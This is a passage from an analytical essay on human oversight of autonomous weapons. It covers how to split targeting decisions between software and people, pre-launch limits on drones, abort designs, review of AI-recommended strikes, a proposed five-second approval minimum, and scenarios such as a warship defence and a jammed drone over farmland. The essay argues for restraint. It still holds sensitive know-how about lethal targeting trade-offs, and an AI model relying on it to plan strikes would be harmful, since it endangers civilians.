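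The three standards differ most on the order to attack armed people. Even with no civilians in the square, the drone may attack a wounded soldier who still has a rifle beside him. Under the directive, three officials could accept that risk. The UN draft would let the state judge whether the drone's effects were sufficiently limited. Only the ICRC's rule would forbid the attack in advance, because it would prohibit using autonomous weapons against people.

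Even the easiest case raises a problem under the tracking condition. If the tank's crew climb out with their hands up, a commander who was watching would have to stop the attack, but the drone will dive anyway. The same can happen with a fire-and-forget missile, but someone has usually looked at the target seconds earlier, whereas with the drone nobody may have looked for 20 minutes. A shorter time limit would reduce the risk, and a working link would let a person stop the attack. The Senate committee's draft, which is built on the American phrase, would apparently require such a link or an equivalent for all three orders, making it stricter than the UN draft on this point.

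## Human oversight fitted to present limits

A military that uses autonomous weapons has to divide each mission between software and people. A sensible division gives software the tasks it has performed well in tests under similar conditions, and leaves people the tasks where software often makes mistakes or where a rare mistake could kill someone. This division will be different on a ship and in a town, and it should change as software improves.

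People can also make some decisions well before a strike if the facts behind them will still be true when the weapon fires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies this reasoning in proposing that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only objects such as tanks and warships. Its legal position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), adds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops searching.

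### Who decides at each step

The table gives one possible allocation for an attack drone with current software and a working link to its operator.

| Step | Who decides | On what information | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | The commander sets the route and boundary; software flies | Maps, friendly positions, places where a crash would be harmless | The drone leaves its boundary or runs out of time |
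| Find | Software flags objects; the operator chooses which to examine | Live video | The operator dismisses the alarm |
| Fix | The operator decides what the object is and whose it is | A closer view and a source the software did not use | The evidence conflicts or is missing |
| Track | Software follows; the operator identifies the target again after any break | Continuous video | The drone loses sight of the target |
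| Target | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority | The identification, recent reports on civilians nearby, legal advice | Doubt about the target's status, or excessive expected harm |
| Engage | Software steers; the operator watches | Live video until impact | The operator aborts, or the software loses its lock |
| Assess | A person, using another drone | Pictures of the result and the mission record | An unexpected result suspends further launches |

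People do most of their work in the fix and target steps, which depend on facts the drone may not have. Software does most of the flying, tracking and steering. It can also veto a strike, for example if it detects a red cross, but it can't approve one.

This division needs staff, time and a reliable link. It would still miss an error that the operator and the software share, such as one from an old report that both rely on.

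### Limits set before launch

If a drone has no communications link, nobody can confirm its target or approve the strike after launch. The commander must instead set limits before launch on what the drone may attack, where, for how long and how many times. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, distinguishes controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and human supervision. When supervision is impossible, the other controls have to be stricter.

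Suppose three civilian vehicles an hour stray into a search area, and the drone's detector mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a 20-minute search that finds no real tank, the drone will meet about one civilian vehicle, and the chance that it attacks one is about 2 per cent. In a five-hour search it will meet about 15, and the chance rises to 26 per cent. Searching a larger area also raises the chance. A commander who shortens the search therefore reduces this risk even if the estimated error rate is wrong.

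A limit on the number of strikes guards against faults that every drone shares. A commander with 50 drones can launch five, inspect the results and then decide whether to send the rest. If the software fails in the local terrain, it will misdirect at most five drones. However, the first launch gives the enemy some warning.

SIPRI (2024) asked a group of experts, mostly lawyers, to judge several imaginary weapons that operate without communications. One was an anti-tank loitering munition that was 85 per cent accurate over open ground in clear weather. Many thought this was too low for any use. Others would allow it in some places if a failed drone would simply hit the ground. In another version, machine learning raised the accuracy to 95 per cent but made the weapon less predictable, and about half the experts objected to machine learning itself. Most rejected any weapon that keeps learning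 to recognise targets after launch.

The most useful result is that most of the experts found an attack problematic, if not impermissible, when at least two of the target, the surroundings and the weapon were unpredictable. This is informed opinion rather than a measurement, but commanders can use it as a simple check. For example, software that sometimes behaves unexpectedly might be tolerable against tanks in an empty field, but not against pickup trucks or near a village.

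### Deveraux's principles for commanders

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) places most human oversight before launch. Brennan Deveraux, a strategist at the US Army War College, argues that American policy covers the development of autonomous weapons but gives commanders too little guidance on using them. Deveraux proposes guidance in four parts.

*Certification* means that the people who plan or launch these missions have special training and a formal qualification. *Authority* means that policy and orders specify which commander may release which weapon. A division or a joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could control less controversial ones. Deveraux believes that a lawful planning process run by certified staff satisfies the American standard of human judgment.

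Under *restrictions*, staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, search areas, permitted targets in each phase of the operation, and how long the weapon may go without contacting a person. They would also have to explain why the mission needs autonomy, for example because of jamming. *Accountability* means investigating unintended engagements and sharing the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation accidents.

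Armies could adopt these principles easily, since they already plan artillery strikes in a similar way. The Pentagon has also long worried about how widely and how long autonomous weapons search. Deveraux cites Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who said the Pentagon successfully tested a small autonomous munition called LOCAAS. It never fielded the weapon, according to Work, because leaders feared unintended engagements, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

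Certified staff can complete every item on the checklist and still describe the target badly. One of Deveraux's examples is a "minefield from the sky", a group of drones that circle over an area and attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. Bulldozers, excavators and some tractors also run on tracks. In another example, drones over an enemy supply route may attack any group of three or more vehicles, which would include three cars full of people fleeing the fighting.

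With current software, a list of permitted targets is safer than a list of forbidden actions, which leaves the drone free to attack anything its writers forgot to include. Deveraux still prefers to forbid particular actions because a short list of permitted targets would make the weapons less useful, which is true.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control while the weapon is in use, and that autonomous weapons may need to operate at human speed. The argument is persuasive for a search along a road, where the facts change constantly, but it is too strict for an attack on air-defence radars in an area the commander knows well, where a decision made 20 minutes earlier will usually still be sound.

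### A working way to abort

Designers can build a drone to attack unless it receives a signal to stop, or to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Jamming makes a drone that attacks by default impossible to recall and prevents its operator from seeing what it is doing. A drone that stops by default is much safer for civilians, but the enemy can defeat it by jamming it. Stopping by default makes sense in a town, while attacking by default may be acceptable in an empty area where the limits on place and time protect civilians.

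If nobody can deactivate a weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup in case that mechanism fails. But the ICRC does not accept that such a device fulfils the attacker's duty to take precautions. The law may require an army to use a different weapon if it could feasibly do so and that weapon would reduce the danger to civilians by letting a person intervene.

Operators also have to know which of their actions will start an attack. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army put its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, this safeguard failed in a second accident, when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. The change automatically triggered an engagement, and the missile destroyed an American F/A-18. The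 officer either did not know that this would happen or forgot under pressure. More time to press a stop button might not have helped an officer who didn't realise an attack had begun.

### Approving a strike recommended by AI

The Australian Army article on The Cove drafts five procedures for units that have to judge AI recommendations before official doctrine covers them. Its author offers them as examples to test and adapt:

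- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag a recommendation if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has recently changed. A flag does not stop the strike but requires fuller records.
- A second officer must approve strikes above a certain threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm.
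- The legal officer asks five questions, about independent evidence, proportionality, the data's origin, Australia's own rules, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
- After the strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the evidence that people used to check it.

The legal officer's last question is clever and quick to act on. If the commander can name something worth asking, and the target is not about to move or attack, the unit should take ten seconds to ask it.

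Other parts of the draft are weaker. Reading a confidence of 0.94 aloud may encourage people to trust it. The flag would miss an error in a trusted record, and such an error reportedly made the school in Minab a target. A second officer who looks at the same screen adds little. In the article's scenario the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six for each question and its answer. The draft also doesn't specify which answers should stop a strike, so a unit would have to add that.

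The procedures would work much better if staff answered most of the questions before the target appeared. They also need to limit each reviewer's workload, because reviewers come to treat even a good checklist as a formality after enough repetitions. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Having two people review each target separately would take 42 people, about twice the reported size of a Maven cell but far fewer than in targeting cells before Maven.

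Reviewers might not use the time a cap guarantees them carefully, so the army would still have to test them with false cases. Some targets would take far more than ten minutes to review, so the cap should be lower for strikes on people than for strikes on radar stations.

### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to guarantee a human operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt.

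The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a new situation. ARI reports that people need about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture and that extra time helps until about 7 seconds. Its sources are a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian military study of ways to tell friend from foe. Noticing cars and lanes on a road is much easier than judging whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender. The research supports five seconds as a minimum for noticing what is happening, but not as enough time to decide whether to kill someone.

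ARI accepts that time alone is not enough and calls the rule a precondition for meaningful oversight. But it also argues that the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. That figure covers the whole engagement, so it is not directly comparable to five seconds for the decision. Still, it suggests that five seconds would often produce the rubber-stamping that ARI wants to prevent.

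The five-second minimum for each approval would matter most for swarms. One operator would need more than eight minutes to approve 100 strikes, so the army would have to add operators, send the drones in waves or request a waiver. The rule would change little for ordinary strikes, since it would still allow 12 approvals a minute, which is far too fast. It could do harm if commanders began to treat five seconds as the normal time for approving a strike.

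A drone without a link could not meet the requirement, so every such mission would need a waiver. That is a real drawback, but the waivers would also force the army to record how often it sends weapons that nobody can stop. ARI's main achievement may be making human approval the default and requiring commanders to justify exceptions. Senator Mark Kelly took a broader approach in June 2026, adding a provision to the annual defence bill that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

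### Records and wider autonomy

An army can collect evidence about its software before trusting it with a decision. For example, the software can record which objects it would have attacked while people continue to choose the targets. Investigators can then compare these records with what the objects turned out to be. This method costs little and uses real conditions, including the enemy's camouflage. But the army learns less about objects that nobody investigated, and it can't treat the operators' choices as the correct answers, because operators make mistakes too.

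Such trials should cover the exact task the army wants to hand over. Thousands of successful final dives would justify more trust in terminal guidance, but would provide no evidence about how well the weapon chooses targets. Showing that wrong strikes are rare will also take thousands of trials. An army could widen autonomy in steps, perhaps from tanks in open fields to tanks in woodland, and return to the earlier limits if errors increased. Cummings calls for physical test ranges and common testing standards, which would help with such trials.

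ARI also proposes that suppliers provide a "model card" before winning a contract. The card would describe the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the model has passed tests, its known failures and its unsuitable uses. Maven shows why commanders need this information. Its image-recognition software was trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was not useful for monitoring refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until the military added satellite images from there. A card can't list failures that nobody has found, and it goes out of date when the software changes. The Cove suggests that an update to a targeting model could trigger a new legal review.

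Good records also help establish responsibility. When Ramos's platoon fired on the wrong location, Ramos immediately told his commander that he himself had made the decision and was responsible for it. After a strike involving several officers, a supplier and an AI model, it may be much harder to tell who decided what. The record should therefore include the software version, the limits, the evidence, any warnings and the name of the person who approved the strike or the launch.

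A drone that explodes usually destroys its own records, so the launching unit has to store as much as possible beforehand. Deveraux acknowledges that drones without a link could attack without anyone knowing. An army that can't inspect the results of a mission can't count it as a success or use it to justify wider autonomy.

### A ship under missile attack

A warship's radar detects a missile 28 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The captain has already used intelligence about the threat and the routes of friendly and civilian aircraft to decide when, and in which directions, the crew may switch the ship's defences to automatic. Software finds and tracks the missile. The crew have at most 47 seconds to approve an interception 6.5 kilometres from the ship, enough time to check the object's speed, height and course against known flights. If the interceptor misses, the close-range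 gun fires automatically unless someone stops it.

The crew would have about two seconds to approve the same interception if the missile were flying at 800 metres per second. Both defences should then fire automatically, with a person able to stop them. ARI exempts defences of this kind from the five-second minimum.

The worst danger is that the ship shoots down an aircraft. The crew can reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only at objects that fly like the expected missiles, for example fast, low and straight towards the ship. This would exclude an airliner climbing at normal speed. It would also exclude missiles that dive from a great height, which would need a separate profile, and slow attack drones, which usually leave time for a person to approve firing. When the attack ends, the crew switch off the automatic mode and examine what the ship fired at.

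Deveraux points out that people contribute little after they activate such a system, so most of the human judgment in this mission comes before the first alarm. That is acceptable against a target as distinctive and urgent as an incoming missile.

### A jammed drone over an evacuated strip

An enemy armoured unit is about to cross a strip of farmland 5 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide. The civilians left two days ago, and jamming stops radio-controlled drones from working there. The commander should first look for a more controllable weapon. On the ICRC's view of precautions, the law might require using a fibre-optic drone if one could reach the strip.

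If the strip is too far away for a cable, the brigade commander may send drones that search by themselves, provided their software has passed tests in similar terrain, weather and season. They may attack only tanks inside the strip, for no more than 20 minutes. Scouts must have checked recently that no civilians have returned, and friendly vehicles must stay out until the time is up. A drone that finds no tank disarms itself and comes down in the strip. The commander launches five drones, and sends more only after scouts or a reconnaissance aircraft have inspected the results.

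Here the target and surroundings are fairly predictable, so the main uncertainty is the software. Most of SIPRI's experts would probably have found this combination easier to accept than the alternatives, although about half objected to machine learning in any weapon of this kind. If villagers begin to return, the surroundings also become unpredictable, and the commander has to cancel further launches. Drones already in the air will keep searching, which is the main reason for the short time limit.

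These limits would not protect a tank crew trying to surrender. They might also fail to protect an armoured ambulance, since some armies build ambulances on the same tracked chassis as their fighting vehicles. The software can block an attack when it detects a red cross, but mud or smoke may hide the symbol. The commander accepts those risks by launching and must answer for that decision. The mission is defensible with these limits, but it would not be if the order covered every tracked vehicle or lasted all day.

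### A strike on a person in a town

Intelligence software might link a man's phone to an armed group, and a drone might film someone who looks like him entering a house. No current software should then decide whether to attack him. The man's status, his surroundings and the software's behaviour are hard to predict. Even a signal that seems clear can be ambiguous. According to the ICRC, some states treat a white flag as a surrender and others only as a request to talk.

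The most important safeguard is a second source that does not depend on the phone data or the video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software proposes 100 people, 90 of whom are fighters. An informant network confirms 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the others. If the army strikes everyone the software proposed, it attacks 90 fighters and ten people who are not. Requiring confirmation reduces this to 72 fighters and one person who is not, which spares nine people but lets 18 fighters go for the moment. The trade-off is real, and it would be much worse if the informants were only repeating suspicions they had heard from the army.

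Confirming the man's identity does not show who else is in the house, so the officer also needs recent observation of the building, an estimate of the harm to its occupants and neighbours, and legal advice. An officer with authority over the strike then approves or refuses it. The operator watches until impact and can steer the drone to an empty place chosen in advance. If the link fails, the drone aborts. Software may steer towards the chosen point, but it may never switch to another person.

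All this takes time, and the man may leave, but usually the army can look for him again. If he is setting up a rocket that will hit troops within a minute, the officer has much less time but much better evidence, because the operator can see what the man is doing.

### Limits under pressure

Commanders may ignore these limits when a battle goes badly. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people could verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In Deveraux's scenario for a swarm of protective drones, a commander can drop human supervision if the unit comes under attack. History partly supports this worry. The ICRC notes that armies have generally supervised their automatic missile defences but have used mines with far less restraint, with unacceptable consequences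 for civilians.

Engineers can make limits harder to ignore by building the boundary, timer and list of targets into the drone, so that a unit can't change them without a code from a higher headquarters. Targeting software can withhold the next case until the reviewer has entered a second source, and can record every override. These measures would make hasty and careless changes less likely, but they would sometimes delay a commander with a good reason to change the limits. They would not stop a government that had decided to ignore the limits.

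An army could also lose battles because of the limits. If it doesn't let drones choose lorries as targets on a public road, it gives up some attacks on the enemy's supplies, which may matter more than the enemy's tanks. Deveraux argues that a unit in danger of being overrun should need less certainty about its targets. The law also allows for the pressure of battle, but the danger to the soldiers does not make the software any better at telling a supply lorry from a bus.

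An army can reduce the military disadvantage of human oversight by giving brigades and battalions the authority to launch well-tested weapons, improving its communication links and planning search areas in advance. Some disadvantage will remain, though its size is unknown. A country fighting for survival may reasonably accept more risk to its own troops and equipment than a country at peace, but it has less reason to impose that risk on civilians who have no say.

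Campaigners worry instead that detailed rules make autonomous weapons look acceptable. A scheme that permits more autonomy after good tests does open the way to more autonomy, and manufacturers will push for it to happen quickly. But without rules, the weapons already in use would remain, and commanders would have to invent their own limits, as the officer in The Cove's scenario had to do.

A scheme based on reliability is not enough for people who believe that a machine should never choose a person to kill, because better software could eventually meet its requirements. They can support a permanent ban on autonomous attacks against people, alongside limits on attacks against other targets. The ICRC thinks such a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed the weapons, but it is already late for that if Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test in Ukraine is true.
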